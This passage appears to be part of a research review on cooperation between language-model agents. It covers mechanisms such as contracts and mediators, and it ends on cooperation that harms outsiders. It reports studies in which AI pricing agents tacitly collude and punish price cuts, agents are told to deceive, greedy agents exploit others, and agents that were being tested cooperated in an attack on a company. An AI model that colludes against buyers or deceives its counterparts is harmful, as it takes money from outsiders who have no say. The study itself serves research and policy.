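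The other rows do not fit a simple link between cooperation and teamwork. Models that gave more to the public good wrote less accurate and less complete reports. The two shared-resource rows list large effects on quality in opposite directions, although the games differ only in whether members can punish each other. This often happens when two measures are closely related and the analysis cannot separate their effects.

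The estimates are also probably less certain than they look. The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but the games provide only one profile per model, so there are really only 41 cases for estimating the effects of six game measures and five measures of size and ability. The equation for the scores appears to have no term for other differences between models, so repeated reports from one model count as nearly independent.

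The games take much less time than the full task, with a median of 1.5 minutes for all six compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific report. They could therefore be a practical way to screen models if they predicted the performance of models outside the analysis.

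## Mechanisms that let language-model agents cooperate

A model that maximises only its own points has no reason to cooperate in a single round of the lake game, however well it reasons. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instructs every model to maximise its own points and compares four mechanisms that change the game and can make cooperating the selfish choice: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts.

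### Six models and four games

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The prompts gave the actions neutral labels and never named the games. Language models are bad at choosing at random, so each model stated a probability for every action and a program used those probabilities to pick one.

Two of the games appeared earlier. The Prisoner's Dilemma had the same payoffs as the lake game, and the public goods game was the three-player fund with a multiplier of 1.5.

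In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both would earn 5 by naming 5, but a seller who undercuts to 4 earns 6. The same incentive applies at 4 and at 3, so both end up naming 2.

In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest in the other's business, and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If the first player invests and the second keeps everything, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20.

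Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, though less often in the public goods game.

### How the agents used the mechanisms

Under repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, and they saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. Under reputation, the chance of another round was the same, but each player got random new partners. In the simpler version of reputation, players saw their partner's recent rounds. In the fuller version, they also saw the recent records of the partner's earlier partners, and of those players' partners.

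A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates their move to it, following a plan that all the players can read. Tewolde and colleagues had each model propose a plan specifying what the mediator should do for each possible number of delegating players. The models then voted, each approving any number of proposals, and the proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Finally, each model either chose an action itself or delegated to the mediator.

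The models proposed and voted on contracts in the same way. A contract attached a whole number of points to each action. The other players gave that many points to whoever took the action, or received them from that player if the number was negative. After the vote, each model decided whether to sign, and the contract took effect only if everyone signed. In the lake game, a contract that awards 2 points for cooperating changes a player's payoff to 1 + p_i, so cooperating earns 1 point more whatever the partner does.

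### A mediator on the lake

Suppose the mediator cooperates for both firms if both delegate, and defects for a firm that delegates alone. The table gives A's payoff.

| A's choice | B delegates | B defects | B cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and does better if B delegates too. The mediator, which pays nobody and has no power to punish, works because it lets A cooperate only if B does. A can't do this when the two firms choose separately and at the same time.

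The plan for a lone delegator is essential because if the mediator cooperated for A even when only A delegated, B could defect and get 3 while A got 0. Delegating would then be the same as cooperating unconditionally. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed plans made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games.

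### How much each mechanism achieved

The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, calculated from their average payoffs. Zero means that they did as badly as if everyone had defected, and 100 per cent means that they did as well as if everyone had cooperated fully.

| | All four games | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public good | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
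| No mechanism | 7% | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 23% | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% |

The Trust Game overstates how well reputation works, because investing raises the players' total from 8 to 20 whether or not the second player shares. The score therefore reflects how often the first player invested. In the other three games, the two versions of reputation average only 16 and 21 per cent.

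Mediation did much worse than contracts in the public goods game, probably because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. Only about 30 per cent of the possible three-player groups contain neither model, and under a plan like the one above, one player who doesn't delegate ends cooperation for the other two. A contract also needs everyone's agreement, but the models nearly always signed the winning contract, which then gave each player a reason to cooperate whatever the others did.

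Contracts could also divide the gain unevenly, which the average does not show. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with an average of 0.85 points, less than the 1 it would have had if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B ended with 1.78. These figures varied a lot between repetitions, but a contract can raise the total and still leave one signatory worse off.

### Selection for higher payoffs

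Users can switch to whichever model earns them the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which a type becomes more common if it earns more than the population's average and rarer if it earns less. If x_i is the share of type *i*, its rate of change is

x_i × (payoff of type i − average payoff).

Suppose there is no mechanism, and half the firms on the lake always cooperate while half always defect. A cooperator averages a payoff of 1 and a defector 2, so cooperators become rarer. Now suppose there is a mediator with the plan above, and half the firms delegate to it while half defect. A firm that delegates averages 1.5 and one that defects gets 1, so delegation spreads.

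The simulation began with equal shares of the six models and ran for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, the realised gain fell from 7 to 2 per cent, because the other models exploited GPT-4o until it disappeared. With repetition, the gain rose from 59 to 99 per cent, and with mediation and contracts it reached almost 100 per cent. The models that earned least under these mechanisms were mostly those that failed to cooperate when it was in their interest, so selection removed them.

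For repetition, this result depends on the starting population, because a population with too few reciprocators would have moved towards universal defection. Selection was also only among six existing models, so the simulation could not produce a new one designed to exploit the mechanism. It also left out reputation, where a model's payoff depends on the whole community rather than on a particular pairing, so we don't know whether selection would have helped there too.

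### What the theorem leaves open

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that if every player prefers some combination of actions to a Nash equilibrium of a game, each of the four mechanisms has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives the players the payoffs of that combination. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, and reputation needs the fuller records. When players see only the last few rounds, as they did in the experiment, the proof establishes a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one.

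The proof uses the idea behind grim trigger. Everyone follows the better plan, and if anyone departs from it, they all return to the old equilibrium. With mediation, for example, every player proposes the mediator described above, approves only that one, and delegates only to it. If a different mediator wins, they all defect.

But universal defection also remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. If B defects, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects. If B rejects every contract, A's signature has no effect. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't show that players will choose it, and it gives no reason to expect one mechanism to work better than another.

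The differences are likely due to how much a firm risks by trying to cooperate. A firm loses nothing by delegating to a well-designed mediator if its partner defects, or by signing a contract that its partner rejects. A firm that cooperates first under repetition or reputation loses 1 if its partner defects. This would explain why contracts and mediation did best, but not why reputation did so much worse than repetition.

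### Why reputation did poorly

The models did not treat reputation as a reason to reciprocate. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. When a partner had just defected, the models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time. Their written explanations hardly ever mentioned reciprocity, but 58 per cent mentioned uncertainty about what the partner would do.

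Early defections made this worse. In the first round, every model except the two Gemini settings free-rode in the public goods game and undercut in the Traveler's Dilemma at least half the time. Later partners saw a record of these defections.

The models cooperated less when they had the fuller records. In theory, these records should have helped, because they show whether a player defected against a known defector or against a cooperator. The prompts presented them as branching, nested lists of matches, which may have made them hard for the models to use. Liu and colleagues similarly found that longer histories often reduce cooperation even between fixed partners.

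In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simpler records, cooperation fell from 54 to 32 per cent as the chance of another round rose from 70 to 90 per cent. This also contradicts the theory, because a longer future should make a good record more valuable.

The agents also had no common standard, such as one of the "leading eight" norms, for judging a record, so each model had to invent its own. The poor result is therefore evidence against giving language models raw histories, not against a rating system that applies a shared rule and tells each player whether a partner is in good standing. Tewolde and colleagues leave such systems to future work.

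### What the comparison assumes

The study involved more than 50,000 decisions, but each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times, so Tewolde and colleagues rely on totals rather than single match-ups. The broad ranking is fairly secure for these six models, but the exact gap between mediation and contracts could easily change with different models. No group had more than three players, and developers have since released stronger models.

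A more important assumption is that agreements are perfectly enforced. A program moved the points automatically, as in Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, so nobody could break a contract. The mediators always followed their published plans. In practice, a firm that delegates to a mediator needs a way to check that the mediator's operator has not changed the plan.

The contracts also required no interpretation, because a program could check whether a player had chosen a given action. A contract to "keep the lake clean" would require someone to decide whether running a filter at half power complies. Even with simple numbers, the models sometimes wrote contracts that failed to make cooperation stable. In the Trust Game, 83 per cent of Claude's contracts made it stable, compared with half to two-thirds of those from each other model.

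### Programs that read each other

Firms could also commit themselves by publishing the code that makes their decisions. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's source code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes Tennenholtz's program CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both firms on the lake submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If B submits it and A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round, without payments or a third party. Mutual defection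 is still an equilibrium too, because A cannot gain by changing its code if B's program always defects.

CliqueBot is fragile, since one extra space in an otherwise identical program would make it defect. A more flexible program looks for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no partner can exploit such a program.

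It is less obvious what two of these programs do when they meet, because each seems to be waiting for the other. In fact they cooperate, provided that they can search for long enough proofs. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If a short enough proof of P exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So the proof exists, and both programs find it. (The full argument also has to keep track of the proof's length.)

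Language models can read and write such programs, which makes the idea easier to test. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first checked whether models understand strategic code. They showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. But tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation get the same label in this test, so a model could score well without distinguishing a partner that retaliates from one it could safely exploit.

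Copies of the model Kimi-K2 then wrote programs to play each other. In each of ten stages, the programs played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. Between stages, each agent could study its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The programs could also read each other's code while playing, but they did so much less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat. The cooperation in this experiment may therefore be due more to repetition than to open code.

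Publishing code also requires that the code makes the decision. A short program meets this condition more easily than a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a strategy. One solution is for the model to write a program and let that program determine the move, as Kimi-K2 did.

### Prompting a model to cooperate

All these mechanisms are meant to make it in a selfish agent's interest to cooperate. Developers and users can instead try to change the agent's goals, most simply through the prompt.

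Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told one group of agents to maximise its payoff, a second, cooperative group to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third to use deception where it helped. Agents of every kind generally did best against the cooperative group. The cooperative agents lost only a few points to the others because they wrote programs that defended themselves.

Under replicator dynamics, a population of cooperative agents was stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximisers always took over. The cooperative instruction may have failed there because tit-for-tat, which is easy to write for the Prisoner's Dilemma, is hard to adapt to a game of movement on a grid.

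A prompt can also tell agents to enforce cooperation. In Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues' *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents split restaurant bills equally, so when one ordered an expensive meal, the others paid part of the price. The prompts gave the eight agents different strategies, such as always ordering the cheap meal and punishing anyone who didn't, and agents tended to copy those who were doing better. In this preliminary study, explicit punishment reinforced cooperation. But because the prompts told agents to punish, the result does not show that models would choose to punish others at a loss to themselves.

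### Training a model to cooperate

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can change the model's behaviour without relying on the user's prompt. In 2025 Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues rewarded a language model for moral behaviour in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that some of the strategies it learned carried over to other simple games. One reward was utilitarian and equalled both players' total payoff. Another penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.

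An agent that fully learns the utilitarian goal keeps cooperating with a defector, as does any player that wants the highest joint payoff. The penalty works more like guilt, deterring the agent from cheating a cooperator but leaving it free to defect against a defector, so it protects the agent better from exploitation.

In the fine-tuning experiment by Liu and colleagues, the effects of training also transferred to new games, even when the actions had different labels. They present the experiment as a test of what causes cooperation to decline, not as a practical remedy. The players in each game were copies of one model, so high cooperation in these games is little evidence of how such a model would fare against a defector.

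In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models specifically to resist exploitation. In one of their games, two players divide hats, books and balls. Leaving the balls aside, suppose there are ten hats, each worth 10 to A and 1 to B, and ten books with the values reversed. Each player requests a number of each item, and if the requests for an item exceed the supply, the players share it in proportion to their requests.

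If each asks only for the items it values highly, both get 100. If both ask for everything, they get half of each item, worth 55. A player who asks for everything while the other shows restraint gets 105, and the other gets 50. With *p* as the probability of restraint, the payoff is

u_i = 55 + 50p_j − 5p_i.

This is the lake game with a cost of 5 and a benefit of 50, so a greedy player gains only 5 while the other loses 50. Ordinary reinforcement learning still made every language model that the researchers trained greedy in this game, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a third game where the players could exchange messages before dividing coins. The greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, which cooperated too readily at a low reasoning setting.

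Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, the method that Duque and colleagues applied to climate investment. Agents trained this way reached higher joint payoffs in all three games and stopped cooperating with greedy partners. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained an ordinary learner against it, the learner did not find a way to exploit the agent and moved towards cooperation. Training requires information about both players' rewards, but the trained agent needs only what it can see in the game. All the tests involved two players who met repeatedly, so they don't show how such an agent would act in a large group or with a stranger it meets once.

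### Good rules or good dispositions

Tewolde and colleagues argue for rules because a kind agent helps only if its developer or user chooses to make it kind, and anyone who would profit from a selfish one can choose that instead. Competition makes this worse in single encounters, where defectors exploit an agent that always cooperates and so give its owner a reason to replace it. Mechanisms that reward cooperation reverse this competitive pressure, as the replicator simulations illustrate.

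Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner add that generosity may be wrong for an agent that acts on someone's behalf. An agent with access to a person's bank account should not give the money away without permission, and a purchasing agent should not split the difference if its client could get a better deal. In their view, cooperation between such agents has to come from mutual benefit.

Dispositions matter in encounters that rules don't cover. Two agents that meet once, with nobody to enforce a payment or mediate, face the same problem as in the original lake game. They will cooperate only if they care about something besides their own points. The same problem arises when agents know which round is the last. In the last round of de Melo and colleagues' game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated with generous partners, while GPT-5.2 defected.

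Rules are also incomplete. If a contract pays for each hour that a filter runs, an agent that cares only about the payment will keep running the filter after it clogs. An agent with some concern for the other firm would clean it, even though the contract doesn't mention cleaning. Someone must also set up the mechanism, and because that is a public good, a selfish agent would rather leave it to others.

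The evidence so far favours rules where someone can enforce them, because contracts and mediation led models to cooperate without being told to be kind. It also counts against training agents to cooperate unconditionally. But Piche and colleagues' agents suggest that agents can be both cooperative and hard to exploit if they respond to how their partners behave, and an owner would have little reason to remove that disposition. To compare rules and dispositions directly, researchers could put such agents into the CoopEval games alongside selfish ones, with and without each mechanism, and let the more successful agents become more common. Tewolde and colleagues note that their mechanisms have yet to be tested with fine-tuned agents.

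## When cooperation between agents harms outsiders

An agent that cooperates reliably and resists exploitation is a good partner, but whether it is good for outsiders depends on what the partners are cooperating to do.

### A bystander at the lake

Suppose the two firms' filters drain into a stream where a farmer raises trout. The trout can stand the residue from one filter, but if both run, the farmer loses 3.

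| | Firm A | Firm B | Farmer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Only A cooperates | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

Defecting is still the dominant action for each firm, and mutual cooperation still raises the firms' joint payoff from 2 to 4. But it lowers the total payoff for the firms and the farmer from 2 to 1. A contract that resolved the firms' dilemma would create a new external effect, and the farmer would lose more than the firms gained.

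Whether a game is a social dilemma therefore depends on who counts as a player. If the farmer counts as a third player, with no move to make, mutual cooperation no longer leaves everyone better off, so the game stops being a dilemma. The best outcome for the three together is a single filter.

Dafoe and colleagues give everyday examples of cooperation that societies forbid because it harms outsiders, such as students sharing answers in an exam. In 2026, AI agents that were being tested cooperated in an attack on an outside company.

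### Sellers and buyers

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in price competition. Suppose two sellers make similar products at a cost of 1 per unit and have a hundred potential customers. If each seller sets the most profitable price given the other's, both charge 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. The table uses the standard demand formula from the two main experiments on pricing agents. The buyers' column shows consumer surplus, which is what the products are worth to buyers minus what they pay.

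| | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 71.5 |
| A charges 1.92, B charges 1.47 | 11.8 | 36.8 | 59.0 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 32.7 |

The sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means keeping the price high. If both do so, together they gain about 23 and the buyers lose about 39. Effects that work only through prices usually don't count as externalities, but that rule assumes a competitive market. Here some customers go without a product they value at more than it costs to make, and no seller gains what they lose.

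Economists call this kind of cooperation collusion, and tacit collusion if the sellers never discuss it.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would start colluding without instructions to do so. Their sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how much each action is worth in each situation. The actions were 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table had 15 × 225 = 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated the entry for the price it had just charged:

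new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

Here α is the learning rate and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profit. At first the programs chose prices at random, then they increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They had no information about demand and could communicate only through their prices.

The programs' profits were 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. With one typical setting, the figure was 85 per cent for two sellers, 64 per cent for three and 56 per cent for four.

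High prices alone would not prove collusion, since a badly trained program might overcharge by mistake. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one of two trained programs to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The original cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not retaliate, priced almost competitively.

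This seems to conflict with the experiment by Foerster and colleagues, where independent learners almost always ended up defecting. One likely reason is that the Q-learners experimented for so long. In the typical setting, random choice alone led them to try each price in each situation about 20 times, which gave them many chances to learn how a rival reacts to a price cut. But such long experimentation makes the method impractical. Training took 850,000 periods on average in one mid-range setting, or 97 years if prices changed every hour, although prices began to rise much earlier.

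### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training because they already contain a good deal of information about pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in the same simulated market. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, as well as its own earlier notes. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting collusion or revealing that its rival was a program.

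The researchers ran two versions of the prompt 21 times each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. In the first version, agents were told repeatedly that profit was the goal, and they earned close to the monopoly profit. In the second, agents were told that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more, and they charged less, though their prices still averaged 1.69. A merchant who chose the first wording would have no reason to expect customers to pay higher prices because of it.

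The agents sometimes wrote in their notes that they should avoid starting a price war. To find out whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, and fell by 0.038 when the sentence was about undercutting the competitor instead. Both replacements erased the agent's other notes, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Each effect was only about 5 per cent of the monopoly mark-up, so concern about price wars is probably one cause among several.

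In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profit averaged 27.2 per seller, only 43 per cent of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32, so the agents were not coordinating very well on a single price. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

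Other experiments have found different forms of collusion. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to sell and divided the market between them. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) starts two sellers with no extra instructions, then revises their shared prompt over repeated rounds in several simulated markets. A company that kept whichever prompt earned the most could end up colluding without intending to.

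### How well collusion survives in messier markets

These sellers were mostly copies of each other, which real competitors seldom are. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, mainly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and "myopic" agents to care about immediate profit. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

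| Sellers | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one myopic | 10% |
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learner that kept learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

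Most of these results follow from the conditions for reciprocity, which tends to fail when one partner is impatient, defections go unseen or the group is large. These weaknesses make reciprocity unreliable among firms that share a lake, but they also protect buyers in a market by making it harder for sellers to collude.

The exceptions matter for policy because they show that a market with several brands of pricing agent is not necessarily competitive. Three sellers raised prices more than two did, although they took longer to coordinate. A difference in model size hardly helped buyers, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues also found high prices when the two sellers had different prompts.

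The two studies' results on patience seem to conflict. In one, telling GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is preferable to later profit left their average price almost unchanged, at 1.685. But Keppo and colleagues gave a much stronger instruction, telling agents to care only about the present.

Evidence from real markets is more limited. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Stephanie Assad and others of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms raised margins only if all local competitors used them. This pattern is better explained by collusion than by software simply helping each station find a better price. The study concerns older algorithms, though, and companies have started using language models for pricing too recently for comparable data to exist.

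### What competition authorities can act on

Competition law typically targets agreements between competitors. Two programs that monitor public prices and retaliate against price cuts may never make an agreement, and their owners may not know what the programs are doing. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude, and it replied that it would not. A merchant could reasonably rely on that answer and still end up charging collusive prices.

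American officials have responded in two ways. One is to hold companies responsible for understanding their software. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The other is to restrict the exchange of information. The department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted the sharing of data to coordinate prices. The experiment with unequal data offers some support for this approach, since prices rose less when one seller knew less about its rival.

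Neither approach clearly covers independent agents that use only public prices. A regulator could test the agents themselves by running copies in a simulated market, forcing one to cut its price and recording the response, as Calvano and colleagues did. But small changes in a prompt can alter a language model's prices, so the regulator would need to test the version the company uses.

### Mechanisms that work equally well for a cartel

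All four ways of making a partner's payoff count can help sellers collude.

- **Payment:** When one seller has lower costs, joint profit is highest if that seller expands and the other contracts, but the second may then earn less than it would under competition. The Q-learners could not compensate each other, and their share of the possible gain fell from 85 to 71 per cent at the largest cost difference. Side payments could have recovered some of the loss. Courts generally refuse to enforce cartel contracts, but software that transfers money automatically might make a court unnecessary.
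- **Reciprocity:** This is the hardest mechanism for the law to reach, because retaliation against a price cut looks much like ordinary competition.
- **Emotion:** Guilt about letting a partner down can keep a seller from cutting prices, and anger can start a price war against one who does. Hughes and colleagues' guilt-like reward compares only the players' payoffs, so it would not respond to the buyers' losses if both sellers earned the same.
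- **Commitment to a relationship:** A loyal seller refuses a profitable chance to undercut its partner, and people often favour insiders in this way. An agent that maximises the players' joint payoff would go straight to the monopoly price.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that commitments made by several parties, such as contracts, may favour cooperation over coercion more than one-sided commitments do. That may help against threats, but a cartel is also a commitment of this kind. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, Clifton (2020) points out that laws typically don't let people who make threats ask to be jailed if they fail to carry them out. Societies already limit what people can bind themselves to do, and could set similar limits for agents.

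Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless expect large, widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate to do more good than harm. Cooperation by definition helps those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect, and improvements in coercion may largely cancel out when everyone has them. This is plausible if outsiders' abilities improve too, but that would do little for the trout farmer, who loses more than the firms gain and has no move to make.

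### Bringing outsiders in

Outsiders could be parties to the contract. If the trout farmer must also sign, the firms cannot both run filters, because their gain of 2 will not cover the farmer's loss of 3. The three could instead agree that A runs a filter and B pays A 1.5, which leaves each firm with 1.5 and the farmer unharmed. But the firms would have to find everyone affected, and a market may have millions of buyers, each of whom could hold out for more money or leave the bargaining to others. AI agents could negotiate for the buyers, but those agents have weaknesses too. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers, though they had made no agreement with each other, learned strategies that exploited the biases of shopping agents and left consumers worse off.

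A tax can protect people who are absent from the negotiations. If each firm owes 1.5 whenever both filters run, mutual cooperation leaves it with 0.5, less than the 1 it gets without any filters. The firms then have no reason to arrange it. But the harm from overcharging is especially hard to measure. Taxing it requires an estimate of the competitive price, which depends on costs that sellers have reason to exaggerate. If the estimate is too low, the tax also penalises a seller whose costs really are high.

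The remaining option is to give the agents some concern for outsiders. If each firm puts a weight of 0.6 on the other's payoff and none on the farmer's, both run their filters, since 0.6 × 2 is more than the cost of 1. If each also puts a weight of 0.6 on the farmer's payoff, a firm still runs its filter when the other doesn't. When the other does, a second filter would help the other firm by 2 but hurt the farmer by 3, so the firm leaves its own off. The firms then only have to decide which of them runs its filter.

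Owners have little reason to choose such agents. In the pricing example, an agent that valued a pound to the buyers as much as a pound to its owner would charge the production cost of 1 and earn nothing. An agent that gave the buyers less weight would earn some profit, but a rival that ignored them could earn more. The law could require a simpler restraint, such as an instruction not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction, though the effect on other models may differ.

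Someone also has to decide how much weight the agent should give to each party's welfare. A seller's agent that counts the welfare of its rival but not its customers will tend to collude, while one that counts only its customers' welfare may bankrupt its owner. Experiments can measure the effects of each choice of weights, but they cannot determine how much buyers, competitors or other affected people ought to count.
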